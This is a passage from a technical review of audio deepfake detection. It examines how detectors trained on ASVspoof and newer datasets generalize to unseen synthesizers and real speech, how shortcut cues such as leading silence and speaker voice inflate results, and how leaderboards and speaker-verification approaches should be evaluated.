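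Huang and colleagues isolated one of these changes, language, by training detectors on English and Chinese and testing them on other languages with the same synthesizers. After 50 passes through the training data, AASIST had an EER of 0.60% on English and 20.25% on Hindi. The version with wav2vec 2.0, which had been pretrained on many languages, had an EER of 0.15% on English and 0.98% on Hindi. A new language can therefore raise one detector's error rate much more than another's, even when both were trained on the same clips.

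### In-the-Wild

The usual cross-dataset test uses In-the-Wild, a collection that Müller, Czempin and colleagues introduced in *Does Audio Deepfake Detection Generalize?* (2022). It contains 37.9 hours of speech from 58 English-speaking politicians and celebrities, taken from social networks and video platforms. The team cut the synthetic clips from 219 video and audio files that their publishers openly presented as deepfakes. In many of them the speaker says something absurd, such as Donald Trump reading *Star Wars*, which makes the labels easy to check. The team then searched for genuine recordings of the same people with a similar style, mood and background noise.

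This method gives reliable labels, but it selects fakes that nobody was trying to pass off as real. It also leaves the synthesizers unknown, so a tester can't calculate an error rate for each one.

Müller and colleagues trained twelve detector designs on the training and development parts of ASVspoof 2019, with several ways of representing the sound. These four results are typical of the better detectors:

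| Detector | ASVspoof 2019 evaluation | In-the-Wild |
|---|---|---|
| RawGAT-ST | 1.23% | 37.15% |
| RawNet2 | 3.15% | 37.82% |
| LCNN-LSTM | 6.23% | 61.50% |
| ResNet18 | 7.39% | 80.21% |

About three quarters of all the combinations they tried had EERs above 50% on In-the-Wild.

The ASVspoof 2019 evaluation part already has new speakers and mostly new synthesizers, so their novelty alone can't explain the collapse in performance on In-the-Wild. With four-second clips, adding that part to the training data lowered RawNet2's EER on In-the-Wild only from 33.9% to 33.1%. Müller and colleagues point out that every part of ASVspoof 2019 comes from the same studio corpus, VCTK. The added data therefore had more voices and more kinds of fake speech, but no new kind of real recording.

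### ASVspoof 5 systems on older data

After ASVspoof 5, Wang and colleagues invited the five leading teams in the open condition to score clips from other datasets. Four agreed. Each test had 3,000 real and 3,000 synthetic clips:

| Team | ASVspoof 5 | ASVspoof 2015 | ASVspoof 2019 | ASVspoof 2021, telephone | ASVspoof 2021, deepfake | In-the-Wild |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T36 | 3.37% | 10.8% | 16.27% | 15.73% | 11.57% | 14.71% |
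| T27 | 3.30% | 10.40% | 17.33% | 18.7% | 10.63% | 13.37% |
| T23 | 4.23% | 12.3% | 16.73% | 13.13% | 14.87% | 10.2% |
| T43 | 4.33% | 10.6% | 26.63% | 25.57% | 14.2% | 6.85% |

The detectors had error rates above 10% even on synthesizers from 2015, so progress in speech synthesis can't be the whole explanation. The ranking of the four detectors also depends on the outside dataset. T43 was the best on In-the-Wild and by far the worst on ASVspoof 2019.

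Wang and colleagues then took one detector design, based on wav2vec 2.0, and trained it separately on three editions of ASVspoof. They tested each version on 14 datasets, including these:

| Test data | Trained on 2015 | Trained on 2019 | Trained on ASVspoof 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-the-Wild | 12.30% | 10.68% | 2.50% |
| DFADD (diffusion and flow-matching TTS) | 20.95% | 15.92% | 1.46% |
| Codecfake (speech rebuilt by neural codecs) | 36.53% | 34.10% | 21.68% |
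| ASVspoof 5 | 19.60% | 10.86% | 10.55% |
| FakeOrReal (older TTS) | 5.92% | 11.88% | 12.63% |
| SONAR (recent TTS) | 19.17% | 33.03% | 25.59% |
| Average of all 14 | 20.32% | 17.04% | 11.74% |

Training on ASVspoof 5 instead of the 2019 data cut the error on In-the-Wild by three quarters, but made almost no difference on the ASVspoof 5 evaluation itself. The 2015 data gave the lowest error of the three training sets on FakeOrReal and SONAR. Newer training data was better on average, but not on every test.

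The table also can't show why training on ASVspoof 5 helped so much with In-the-Wild, because that training set has more modern synthesizers than the 2019 one but also far more speakers, recorded at home instead of in a studio.

### Six environments

In the main part of *TWINSHIFT*, Hong and colleagues tested transfer in every direction among six "environments". Each environment pairs one synthesizer with real speech from one or two collections. They trained each detector in one environment and tested it in all six. RawNet2, which they found somewhat more portable than the other three designs, had these EERs:

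| Training synthesizer (source of real speech) | MeloTTS | Parler-TTS | ElevenLabs | HierSpeech++ | F5-TTS | OZSpeech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeloTTS (ASVspoof 2019, In-the-Wild) | 0.3% | 1.5% | 4.0% | 42.0% | 32.9% | 75.0% |
| Parler-TTS (ASVspoof 2019, In-the-Wild) | 3.7% | 0.3% | 16.8% | 46.5% | 38.6% | 68.3% |
| ElevenLabs (ASVspoof 2019, In-the-Wild) | 9.8% | 4.0% | 0.0% | 50.0% | 46.4% | 65.9% |
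| HierSpeech++ (Expresso) | 11.1% | 14.6% | 10.4% | 1.0% | 48.4% | 48.6% |
| F5-TTS (Emilia) | 39.7% | 29.6% | 40.7% | 55.6% | 0.5% | 45.6% |
| OZSpeech (LibriTTS) | 94.2% | 87.3% | 89.6% | 58.5% | 53.9% | 0.2% |

All four designs had EERs below 5% when tested in the same environment they were trained in. The highest EER in the experiment was 98.4%, for RawBMamba trained on OZSpeech and tested on ElevenLabs.

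How well a detector transferred between two synthesizers often depended on which one it was trained on. RawNet2 trained on HierSpeech++ had an EER of 10.4% on ElevenLabs, but when trained on ElevenLabs it performed at chance on HierSpeech++. Hong and colleagues suggest that some synthesizers leave consistent traces that help a detector learn to recognize other systems, while others leave faint traces specific to them. They also found that training on the more realistic synthesizers, F5-TTS and OZSpeech, did not produce detectors that transferred well.

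The real speech may also explain much of the pattern. In the first three environments it comes from the same two collections, and a detector trained on any one of them did fairly well on the other two despite the new synthesizer. It did far worse wherever the real speech came from other sources. The paper says that the three environments have different speakers, but it lists 24 real speakers and 3,911 real clips for both MeloTTS and Parler-TTS. If those are the same recordings, good transfer between the two is less surprising.

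### Why an error rate can go far beyond chance

Very realistic fakes could push an EER up to about 50%, but not to 94%. At 94%, the detector must be separating the two kinds of speech but ranking them in the wrong order, as in the ten-clip example with swapped labels.

A detector can do worse than chance on a new collection if it relies on a shortcut, a cue that separates real from synthetic clips in one collection but has nothing to do with synthesis. Suppose that 90% of the real clips in a training set have background noise and only 10% of the synthetic clips do. A detector that labels noisy clips as real wrongly rejects 10% of the real clips and accepts 10% of the synthetic ones. If another collection contains mostly quiet studio recordings and noisy fakes, so that the two percentages swap, the same rule rejects 90% of the real clips and accepts 90% of the synthetic ones.

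The *TWINSHIFT* results fit this account. The detector trained on OZSpeech did much worse than chance on MeloTTS, Parler-TTS and ElevenLabs, three synthesizers whose environments share the same sources of real speech. It did only slightly worse than chance when the real speech came from Expresso or Emilia. Detectors trained on MeloTTS, Parler-TTS or ElevenLabs also did worse than chance on OZSpeech, with EERs of 66% to 75%.

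That evidence is circumstantial, because the three synthesizers also have built-in voices, whereas the other three clone voices from a sample. A reversed cue also may not be a shortcut. If one synthesizer made speech smoother than real speech and another made it rougher, a detector that had learned to treat smoothness as a sign of synthetic speech would fail on the second. Either way, such an EER is evidence of a misleading cue and gives no reason to think that the fakes lack detectable traces.

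### Unfamiliar real speech

*AUDETER* allows a more direct test of the real speech because Wang and colleagues made matching synthetic versions of clips from four sources. They trained detectors based on the pretrained model XLS-R on volunteers' recordings from Common Voice and on speech from a single synthesizer. They then tested each detector on a range of TTS systems, first with new Common Voice clips and then with recordings from the US Congress:

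| Training synthesizer | EER, Common Voice | EER, US Congress |
|---|---|---|
| SparkTTS | 10.0% | 48.2% |
| F5-TTS | 15.5% | 66.0% |
| Fish-Speech | 9.7% | 51.0% |
| XTTS | 17.8% | 66.9% |
| VITS | 11.1% | 45.5% |

Both tests used synthetic speech from the same TTS systems. The text differed, but in an earlier comparison new text alone had raised the EER by less than one point. Most of the increase therefore seems to come from the new real speech.

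Someone using such a detector would get false alarms. If the synthetic clips keep roughly the same scores in both tests, the threshold at which the SparkTTS-trained detector made 10% errors on Common Voice would still let through about 10% of the fakes, but the detector would reject more than 48.2% of the genuine Congress recordings. As with HierSpeech++, the EER understates the errors at a threshold chosen on familiar material. Wang and colleagues don't report false alarms at a fixed threshold, so these error rates are inferred from the EERs.

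Detectors did much better on In-the-Wild when their training data included more varied real speech. Two XLS-R detectors trained on real speech from Common Voice and Congress, and on all 21 synthesis systems, had EERs of 5.05% and 4.17%. Using only ten of the 21 systems raised the EERs to 5.52% and 5.18%. Leaving out the Congress recordings raised them to 23.71% and 12.13%, but this also removed the synthetic clips made from those recordings, more than half of the total, so the smaller training set may explain some of the increase.

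Wang and colleagues, the organizers of ASVspoof 5, also see a benefit in uniform real speech. When the real recordings are alike, a detector has fewer incidental differences to exploit and is more likely to learn traces of synthesis. They prefer to put the variety in the evaluation. The two positions are compatible if a training set pairs each kind of real speech with matching fakes, as *AUDETER* does, because a detector can then infer little about the label from the recording source.

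### Old detectors on new speech

Results published in 2026 seem to contradict one another. In *VoxENES 2026*, Sharma and Wang (2026) tested eight public detectors on English and Spanish speech from ten recent synthesizers. The best had an EER of 28.98%, and the other seven ranged from 39.16% to 57.86%. No detector had an EER below 41% on Seed-VC, a voice conversion system.

To simulate compression, noise and other everyday processing, Sharma and Wang processed about 91% of the synthetic clips but none of the real ones. The test's results therefore don't measure how well a detector copes with processed audio.

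Adding white noise to the fakes while leaving the real speech clean lowered the best detector's EER from 26.7% to 17.4% and RawNet2's from 51.3% to 27.9%. These two detectors may simply have associated noise with fake speech. Wav2Vec2-DF's EER rose from 53.9% to 69.5%, as if it associated noise with real speech.

The unprocessed clips are a fairer test, but the detectors still did poorly on them. The best EER was 26.7%, and the rest were between 39.9% and 54.4%. Cutting or padding every clip to four seconds may have made the test harder. Müller and colleagues found in their 2022 study that limiting clips to four seconds nearly doubled the average EER on ASVspoof 2019, from 9.85% to 18.89%.

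The choice of detectors matters more. Three of the eight were trained on ASVspoof 2019 or 2021, two on ASVspoof 5, and two on unspecified mixtures of deepfakes. The last was a speaker recognition model, not a deepfake detector. Training on recent data did not guarantee low error, since the two ASVspoof 5 detectors had EERs of 28.98% and 51.53%. The benchmark measures how well existing public detectors handle new speech, so it doesn't show how well a newly trained one could do.

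### What new training data changes

Huang and colleagues addressed that question by training the same two designs on ASVspoof 2019 and on SpeechFake. Both versions faced the same outside datasets:

| Test data | AASIST, 2019 data | AASIST, SpeechFake | wav2vec 2.0, 2019 data | wav2vec 2.0, SpeechFake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-the-Wild | 45.27% | 7.53% | 10.07% | 2.01% |
| WaveFake | 21.17% | 4.30% | 3.48% | 0.58% |
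| CD-ADD | 49.53% | 22.52% | 8.55% | 2.42% |
| FakeOrReal | 36.08% | 23.35% | 6.18% | 6.00% |
| CFAD (Chinese) | 43.95% | 34.32% | 20.53% | 12.39% |

Training on SpeechFake improved every result in the table, though by very different amounts. Matching the training language to the test language was not decisive. A wav2vec 2.0 detector trained only on the Chinese part of SpeechFake had an EER of 3.34% on the English clips of In-the-Wild, compared with 2.62% for one trained only on the English part.

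Amphion Team's *TEFFIC-AUDIO* (2026) describes a detector, Teffic-Audio, trained on 14 collections of synthetic speech and five more collections of real speech. Its EER on In-the-Wild was 1.32%. The team also trained AASIST in the same way, and its EER on In-the-Wild was 2.2%, compared with 43.0% for the public version trained on ASVspoof 2019. AASIST is a small network without a pretrained speech model, so its earlier failure on In-the-Wild was largely due to its training data. However, the retraining raised its EER on ASVspoof 2019 from 0.83% to 16.2%.

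Several training sets now bring the error on In-the-Wild down to about 2%, but a detector that does well there can still do badly on other tests. An XLS-R detector that Wang and colleagues trained on *AUDETER* reached 1.87% on In-the-Wild but 22.80% on DFADD, where the original version of the same detector had scored 7.54%. They attribute this to synthesizers with unusually strong traces, such as SparkTTS and BigVGAN, dominating the training. When they trained a similar detector without those two at first and introduced them later, its EER fell from 27.68% to 6.27% on DFADD and rose slightly on In-the-Wild.

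### Leaderboards across many datasets

When a leaderboard covers many datasets, one favorable dataset is less likely to make a detector look better than it is. In *AUDDT*, Zhu, Guimarães and colleagues (2025) review 31 datasets and provide software for running a detector on many of them. Speech-DF-Arena, a public leaderboard, uses 14 test sets. Teffic-Audio has the lowest pooled EER there, at 1.454%, while the public version of RawNet2 is at 46.0%.

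"Pooled" means the leaderboard merges the scores from all 14 sets and uses a single threshold. A detector can separate real from synthetic speech well within each set and still have a high pooled EER if its scores run higher on some sets than on others. Whispeak's commercial detector has an average EER of 3.0% when each set gets its own threshold, but a pooled EER of 8.1%.

The leaderboard doesn't require the test data to be new to the detector. Teffic-Audio's training data includes material from the collections behind ten of the 14 test sets, usually their official training parts. Amphion Team acknowledge this overlap and argue that many of the tests still contain unfamiliar synthesizers. For DFADD, they list 163,500 synthetic training clips, the same number that Huang and colleagues give for the entire dataset. Either the list gives full dataset sizes or the test clips were used in training,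 so Teffic-Audio's perfect score on DFADD is weak evidence. Its EERs of 1.32% on In-the-Wild and 0.25% on SONAR are better evidence.

The team's experiments also show how much the result depends on imitating the test conditions in training. Simply merging the synthetic speech collections gave a pooled EER of 7.16%. Balancing the synthesizers and sources lowered it to 6.46%, and adding more real speech lowered it to 5.44%. Altering the training clips with noise, echoes, packet loss and a range of codecs then lowered it to 1.45%. On the ASVspoof 5 evaluation, that last step cut the error from 13.63% to 1.41%. The codecs included Encodec, which had caused the most trouble in that evaluation, so the detector had now trained on a kind of compression that was previously unseen.

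### Synthesizers that the tester keeps secret

Developers can't train for a particular test if they don't know which synthesizers it uses. The company Podonos runs a leaderboard with 4,524 English clips, half of them real and half from about 25 synthesizers, and doesn't publish the labels or the full list of synthesizers. Each detector must use its own default threshold, and Podonos reports the two kinds of error separately.

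Selvarajan, Verma and Singh (2026), in *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark*, describe the release of October 2026, in which their own company's detectors came first. A selection of the 28 systems shows the range:

| Detector | Real clips flagged as fake | Synthetic clips missed |
|---|---|---|
| ARCAS 290M | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Resemble DETECT-World | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| Hive | 2.4% | 30.5% |
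| Reality Defender | 53.7% | 3.6% |
| NII AntiDeepfake (public) | 0.4% | 58.6% |
| AST trained on ASVspoof 5 (public) | 69.0% | 17.4% |
| AASIST trained on ASVspoof 2019 (public) | 52.6% | 51.1% |

This test reproduces both the poor and the good detection results of 2026. Nine of the eleven systems with downloadable weights were between 47.63% and 62.89% accurate, close to chance, but 13 systems were at least 95% accurate on the same collection. Speech from current synthesizers evidently contains cues that some detectors can find.

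Default thresholds account for part of the gap. NII AntiDeepfake almost never flagged real speech, so a stricter threshold might have caught many more fakes. An EER would show whether it would, but Podonos doesn't report one.

The excellent results also need qualification. The real clips come from VCTK, LJ Speech and LibriTTS, three public corpora that developers commonly use for training. Developers may have trained some detectors on the test recordings themselves, and probably trained all of them on similar ones. Kwok and colleagues found far higher error rates with interviews than with VCTK, so the low false alarm rates may not carry over to other kinds of speech. Vendors now run the clips through their own systems, send in the answers, and see the result before deciding whether to publish it, which favors good scores.

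The ImageCLEF 2026 competition also kept its synthesizers secret by having the competing teams produce many of the fakes. The detector from Kim and colleagues caught every fake made by participants but flagged 11.25% of the organizers' held-out real recordings as fake. The team set its cutoff by ranking all 11,520 test clips and using a fixed count of 960, which someone with a single recording can't do.

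Kim and colleagues' detector may have been trained on output from some of the competition's synthesizers, even though these were undisclosed. The team had generated its own training fakes with popular systems that other teams could also have used. The competition's fakes also imitated 16 target speakers whose real recordings were in the team's training data. The perfect score is therefore good evidence that the detector can identify fakes of unknown origin when they imitate speakers in its training data, but little evidence that it can do so for other speakers.

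### Fakes that actually circulated

The Podonos and ImageCLEF labels are certain because the source of the fakes is known. A recording found online has to be checked before it can be labeled. In-the-Wild included as fakes only files that were openly presented as deepfakes. Deepfake-Eval-2024 used audio that circulated in 2024, and Selvarajan and colleagues cite it as showing that the AUC of open-source detectors fell by about half. For a detector that started near 1.0, that would mean an AUC of about 0.5, which is chance level.

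Any collection of known fakes omits the ones that nobody recognized. These may be the most convincing to listeners, but they are not necessarily the hardest for a detector, since the synthesizers that fool people often differ from those that fool detectors. Including clips that fact-checkers have exposed would add some deceptive fakes, but mainly those that attracted enough attention for someone to investigate.

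Public posts also favor famous people, who have hours of speech online that a synthesizer can copy and researchers can use as genuine comparisons. A call to a relative or a bank in a cloned voice leaves no public copy unless someone records and releases it. Such a call may have passed through a telephone codec and may imitate a private person whose voice is in no collection. In-the-Wild has no such calls by design, so even a perfect score on it would leave a detector's error rate on them unknown.

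## Studies of which cues detectors rely on

Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues (2021), in *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden*, trained a small neural network on ASVspoof 2019 using only the length of the silence before speech begins in each clip. Its EER was 31.09% on the development part, where every synthesizer was seen, and 15.12% on the evaluation part, an open-set test with new speakers and mostly new synthesizers. The unseen synthesizers were easier to detect only because the length of the silence distinguished more of them from real speech.

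A low error rate on held-out synthesizers and speakers shows that some cue carried over from training to the test, but the cue may have nothing to do with synthesis. A high error rate is also ambiguous, because it can result from a shortcut or from domain shift. *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures* (Rubio, Bello and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two. A shortcut requires a cue that correlates with the labels in the training data and a detector that uses it. In domain shift, a change such as a new telephone codec makes the task harder even for a detector that learned the right features. To look for a shortcut, researchers change a single property of the test clips and score them again, retrain the detector without the suspected cue, or examine how its internal representations group the clips.

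### Silence at the ends of clips

TTS developers usually trim silence from their training recordings, so the speech in synthetic clips tends to start almost immediately. In *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?*, Elabid and Arar (2026) found that the median silence at the start of ASVspoof 2019 evaluation clips was 0.77 seconds for real speech and 0.05 seconds for synthetic speech.

When Müller and colleagues trimmed the silence from the test clips only, one detector's EER rose from 7.35% to 35.32%. When they trimmed the training clips for RawNet2, its EER rose from 3.61% to 15.50%. They object to the difference in the duration of silence between real and synthetic clips, but not to using silence as evidence, since a synthesizer may fail to reproduce a microphone's faint background noise.

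Trimming only the test clips also makes them unlike the training clips, which could raise the error by itself. Elabid and Arar therefore tried all four combinations of trimmed and untrimmed audio. They left the pretrained model WavLM Base unchanged and trained a small classifier on each of its 12 layers. These are the EERs for the fourth layer:

| Training clips | Test clips | ASVspoof 2019 | In-the-Wild |
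|---|---|---|---|
| Untrimmed | Untrimmed | 1.48% | 18.26% |
| Untrimmed | Trimmed | 7.75% | 17.63% |
| Trimmed | Untrimmed | 5.37% | 16.93% |
| Trimmed | Trimmed | 5.99% | 15.08% |

On ASVspoof 2019, trimming the test clips raised the error rate by 6.27 percentage points, and retraining on trimmed clips lowered it by only 1.76 points. Most of the increase therefore came from removing the cue, and an error rate of about 6% is a fairer estimate of how well this detector tells real speech from synthetic speech by the speech itself.

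In-the-Wild has the opposite pattern: the median leading silence is zero in real clips and 0.24 seconds in fakes. A classifier that used only silence had EERs of 49% to 58% there. A reversed cue like this could produce errors worse than chance, like those in *TWINSHIFT*. But trimming the In-the-Wild clips changed the EER of detectors trained on untrimmed audio by at most 1.11 points at any layer. Trimming the training clips as well lowered the EER by about three points at the fourth layer, which was within the uncertainty from having only 54 speakers. Silence therefore explains little of the high error on In-the-Wild, although it explains much of the low error on ASVspoof 2019.

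Rubio and colleagues added four seconds of silence to the start of each synthetic test clip and kept the threshold fixed. The weighted detection cost of a detector based on XLS-R rose more than 60-fold, from 0.004 to roughly 0.26. The cost of a version trained with randomly trimmed silence rose by about half, from 0.203 to roughly 0.30. Although its cost rose proportionally less, this version was no better even with the added silence, and it was far worse on ordinary clips.

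The detector takes in only about four seconds of audio. If the researchers cut the clips to length after adding the silence, the silence may have pushed out much of the speech, and some of the increase would not be due to a shortcut. Silence at the end of the clips also raised the cost more than 40-fold.

The real and synthetic clips in the newer ASVspoof 5 training set still differ in silence and loudness. When Rubio and colleagues added that set to the 2019 data, the detector's detection cost still rose more than 16-fold with silence at the start of the clips. *Linguistic Bias Mitigation for Spoofing Detection via Gradient Reversal* (2026) reports that the real and synthetic clips in ASVspoof 5 also differ in what the speakers say, so a detector could learn to associate certain sentence patterns with a label.

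### Changing only the real speech

Bona fide cross-testing is the name that Kwok and colleagues give to their pairing of 164 synthesizers with nine kinds of real speech. For seven of those kinds, these are the EERs of three detectors based on wav2vec 2.0, averaged over the synthesizers:

| Real speech | Conformer | TCM | SCL |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCTK, news sentences | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| LibriSpeech, clean audiobooks | 5% | 4% | 3% |
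| LibriSpeech, noisier or accented | 8% | 6% | 10% |
| Meetings, headset microphones | 11% | 14% | 7% |
| Meetings, one distant microphone | 11% | 14% | 14% |
| Celebrity interviews, FakeAVCeleb | 20% | 15% | 12% |
| Celebrity interviews, AV-Deepfake1M | 22% | 15% | 12% |

A detector gives the synthetic clips the same scores in every row, so the differences down each column come entirely from the real clips. All three detectors were trained on ASVspoof 2019, whose real speech comes from VCTK. The 1% figures therefore come from a familiar kind of recording and don't show that news sentences are easy to recognize as real.

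The two meeting rows come closest to a controlled comparison, because they appear to contain the same meetings recorded in two ways. Moving from a headset to a distant microphone doubled the error of SCL and did not change the error of the other two. In the other rows, the microphone, background noise, speaking style and compression all change together. Cross-testing can therefore show that detectors do worse on interviews, but identifying the cause would require another experiment.

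Kwok and colleagues also report the highest EER that any synthesizer produced with each kind of real speech, since an attacker could choose that synthesizer. Depending on the detector, it was 31% to 45% with VCTK and 72% to 99% with the AV-Deepfake1M interviews. The highest of 164 estimates tends to be too high by chance, but not by enough to explain these figures.

### Voices as a shortcut

If the real and synthetic clips in a training set have different voices, a detector can learn the labels by recognizing who is speaking. In *Speaker-Invariant Representation Learning for Spoofing Detection via Gradient Reversal*, Dao, Matrouf and colleagues (2026) looked for this problem in the ASVspoof 5 training data. They used a speaker recognition network to turn each clip into a numerical voice profile, then grouped the profiles into 32 clusters. The real clips fell into a few clusters, and most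 clusters contained only synthetic speech. Real and synthetic clips were more mixed in the ASVspoof 2019 training data.

However, the clusters may not correspond to people. When the team plotted one randomly chosen speaker's clips, the real clips formed a single group and the synthetic clips split up by synthesizer. The profiles evidently reflect traces of synthesis as well as identity, and those traces could separate the clusters even if the same people had supplied both the real and the synthetic speech.

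Cloning the people who supply the real speech prevents a detector from relying on memorized voices, because every voice then occurs under both labels. Jung and colleagues did this with 16 LibriSpeech readers for training and 16 others for testing. The real and synthetic speech also used the same sentences, so a detector couldn't use wording to tell them apart. Their WavLM-based comparison detector still did much worse on a synthesizer it hadn't been trained on. The test had only 200 clips, but the difference is hard to attribute to chance, and memorized voices can't explain it.

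### What removing speaker information gained

Ahmadiadli, Zhang and Khan (2025), in *Beyond Identity*, tried to train a detector to rely less on speakers' voices. They replaced a band of frequencies or a short stretch of time in synthetic clips from ASVspoof 2019 with the same part of a real clip from the same speaker. The detector first learned to tell the altered synthetic clips from unaltered ones, which recognizing the speaker doesn't help with. It then learned to tell real speech from synthetic speech.

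With randomly chosen frequency bands, the EER fell from 43.0% to 27.0% on the ADD 2022 dataset and from 37.7% to 33.1% on In-the-Wild. On FakeOrReal it rose from 49.3% to 59.2%, although the paper's discussion describes a fall. The team retrained the detector's last layer on each dataset before testing, so the datasets were not entirely new to it. They did not measure how much the detector depended on voices, so the gains could come from more varied training clips.

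Several teams worked on the detector's internal representations in 2026. Dao, Matrouf and Evans (2026) used gradient reversal in *Assessing the Impact of Speaker Identity in Speech Spoofing Detection*. This method adds a second output that predicts the speaker. Training improves that output but reverses the adjustment for the layers beneath it, so those layers learn to make speakers harder to tell apart. The later paper by Dao and colleagues replaced the speaker labels with voice profiles from a network trained on speech from 5,994 people. It also added an information bottleneck, which limits how much detail can pass through part of the network.

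Jung and colleagues averaged each training speaker's features, found the five directions in which the averages differed most, and removed those directions from every clip's features. In *Dual-Granularity Orthogonal Disentanglement for Generalizable Audio Deepfake Detection*, Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026) gave their network separate branches for the speaker and for detection, and penalized correlations between the two.

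| Method | Test | EER before | EER after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dao and colleagues, gradient reversal with speaker labels | Average of four datasets | 7.41% | 6.13% |
| Dao and colleagues, voice profiles and bottleneck | Nine datasets pooled | 13.67% | 10.15% |
| Jung and colleagues, removed directions | In-the-Wild | 22.22% | 15.39% |
| Liu and colleagues, separate branches | In-the-Wild | 23.48% | 21.58% |

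All four error rates fell, but the loss of speaker information was probably not the main reason. In the gradient reversal study with speaker labels, the team also trained a version to preserve speaker information, and its average EER fell to 6.53%. Since removing and preserving speaker information helped almost equally, the benefit may come from having a second task to learn. On the evaluation part of ASVspoof 5, both versions did slightly worse than the original detector.

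In the nine-dataset study, the bottleneck alone lowered the pooled EER to 11.83%, more than half of the total improvement. On SONAR, it lowered the error from 24.37% to 9.37%, but the full method, which also suppressed speaker information, had an error of 23.17%.

The largest drop, reported by Jung and colleagues, is between detectors that used different layers of WavLM. Their method used layers 8 and 22, whereas the ordinary detector used only the last layer. Their measurements offer little support for their claim that speaker identity dominates WavLM's features. On a scale from −1 to 1, the last layer scored 0.026 for how well clips grouped by speaker and 0.118 for how well they grouped into real and synthetic.

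Liu and colleagues made the cleanest comparison because they tested the same network with and without the penalty. The network gained 1.9 points with the penalty. They left for future work a controlled test of whether the network had been able to infer the labels from the speakers' voices.

### The Identity Sensitivity Score

Dar and Ross (2026), in *Probing Speaker Identity Sensitivity in Audio Deepfake Detectors*, tried to measure reliance on speaker identity for individual clips. Let p(A) be the detector's probability that clip A is fake. A separate speaker recognition network measures how similar A sounds to another speaker S, and the method adds that similarity to the detector's log-odds:

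p(A | S) = σ( log[p(A) / (1 − p(A))] + α × similarity(A, S) )

The function σ turns log-odds back into a probability, and α, set to 5, controls the size of the adjustment. After repeating this for ten speakers, Dar and Ross take the spread of the middle half of the results:

ISS(A) = 75th percentile of p(A | S) − 25th percentile of p(A | S)

On ASVspoof 2019, the median Identity Sensitivity Score (ISS) was 29 times higher for AASIST's wrong decisions than for its correct ones, and 52 times higher for RawNet2's. Dar and Ross interpret this as a sign that identity-sensitive decisions are more likely to be wrong.

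The calculation adds a number to the detector's output rather than giving the detector another voice to classify, and the same addition moves a probability near 0.5 much further than one near 0 or 1. If the middle half of the similarities runs from 0.05 to 0.15, the adjusted probabilities for a clip with p = 0.5 run from 0.56 to 0.68, which gives an ISS of about 0.12. For a clip with p = 0.999 and the same similarities, the ISS is about 0.0003, nearly 400 times smaller. A detector whose output did not depend on the voice at all could therefore produce ratios of 29 or 52, provided that its probabilities tended to be nearer 0.5 when it was wrong than when it was correct.

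Dar and Ross acknowledge this connection with close decisions. They correctly reply that two clips with p = 0.51 can still have very different scores, but the difference then comes entirely from the speaker recognition network. Any other detector that gave both clips 0.51 would get the same two scores.

The ISS also predicted errors better than the detector's confidence did. For AASIST, the AUC for identifying wrong decisions was 0.954 with the ISS and 0.936 with confidence alone. The score could therefore help people choose which clips to check by hand. The result suggests that a voice profile contains some information about which clips are difficult, but it does not show that AASIST uses that information.

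Dar and Ross also reply with results on A18, an attack in ASVspoof 2019 that their paper classes as a hybrid of TTS and voice conversion. RawNet2's wrong decisions on A18 had a lower ISS than its correct ones, which they see as evidence that the score responds only to identity-driven errors. The ISS would also be lower if RawNet2 had made those mistakes confidently, and they don't report its confidence on that attack.

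Their most direct evidence comes from using FreeVC, a voice conversion system, to give real clips other speakers' voices. For each detector, they chose 500 real clips it had classified correctly, half with the highest ISS and half with the lowest. AASIST's output changed by an average of 0.107 for the high-ISS clips and 0.006 for the low-ISS clips, a 19-fold difference. For RawNet2 the difference was 31-fold.

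The high-ISS clips probably scored closer to 0.5 before conversion, so any disturbance would tend to shift their scores more. Voice conversion also turns a real clip into a synthetic one, and a good detector should raise its score. Converting each clip into its own speaker's voice would show how much of the shift comes from FreeVC's traces alone, and comparing log-odds instead of probabilities would reduce the bias toward larger shifts in clips near 0.5. Dar and Ross did neither, and they describe their results as consistent with reliance on identity, not proof of it. They say that a causal account would need experiments on training.

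### Detectors that check the claimed speaker

Some detectors deliberately use the speaker's identity. King defines speaker verification as checking whether a clip comes from the person it is supposed to come from. Pianese, Cozzolino and colleagues (2022) used speaker verification as the detector in *Deepfake audio detection by speaker verification*.

One detection method needs a claimed identity and some genuine recordings of that person. A network converts the questioned clip and the reference recordings into voice profiles. The method then compares the clip's profile with the average reference profile or with the most similar one, and labels the clip fake if the similarity is too low. The method is trained only on real speech, so every synthesizer is unseen.

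The EERs below compare this approach with two detectors trained on ASVspoof 2019:

| Detector | ASVspoof 2019 | FakeAVCeleb | In-the-Wild |
|---|---|---|---|
| RawGAT-ST, trained on real and fake speech | 1% | 66% | 53% |
| LCNN-LSTM, trained on real and fake speech | 3% | 39% | 33% |
| H/ASP, compared with the average reference | 17% | 11% | 27% |
| POI-Forensics, compared with the closest reference | 10% | 21% | 15% |

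The verification methods were worse on ASVspoof 2019 and better elsewhere. Training only on real speech does not guarantee generalization to new synthesizers, although Pianese and colleagues argue that it does. A new synthesizer can defeat the method by copying the voice more accurately, as A17 nearly did to a speaker verification system in ASVspoof 5.

Other researchers compare individual speech sounds instead of whole clips. In *Phoneme-Level Analysis for Person-of-Interest Speech Deepfake Detection*, Salvi, Negroni and colleagues (2025) report that this approach is about as accurate as earlier methods and lets an analyst see which sounds don't match. In *Profiling the Voice* (2026), researchers at Wuhan University build a statistical model of how a public figure pronounces each sound, again using only genuine recordings.

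These detectors need a different test design. The detector must have reference recordings of the speaker, but the data used to train the voice-profile network should not include that person. FakeAVCeleb is a weak test because its videos come from VoxCeleb2, which was used to train all the verification networks. The fakes must also imitate the claimed person, because a synthetic clip in another voice is easy to reject and is a poor test of resistance to cloning.

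The reference recordings should come from different occasions and equipment than the genuine test clips. On ASVspoof 2019 and In-the-Wild, Pianese and colleagues used all of a person's other real clips as references, and some may have come from the same recording session as the test clip. The method could then accept a genuine clip partly because the room and microphone matched. *Neural Encoding Detection is Not All You Need for Synthetic Speech Detection* (2026) raises this concern about voice profiles and adds that references recorded when the person was younger increase the risk of false alarms. A useful test would therefore vary the age, source and number of the references while keeping the test clips the same.

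The labels also have to change. An ordinary detection test labels a genuine recording of an impersonator as real speech, but a detector that checks the claimed speaker should reject it.

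## From a test error rate to decisions about real calls and recordings

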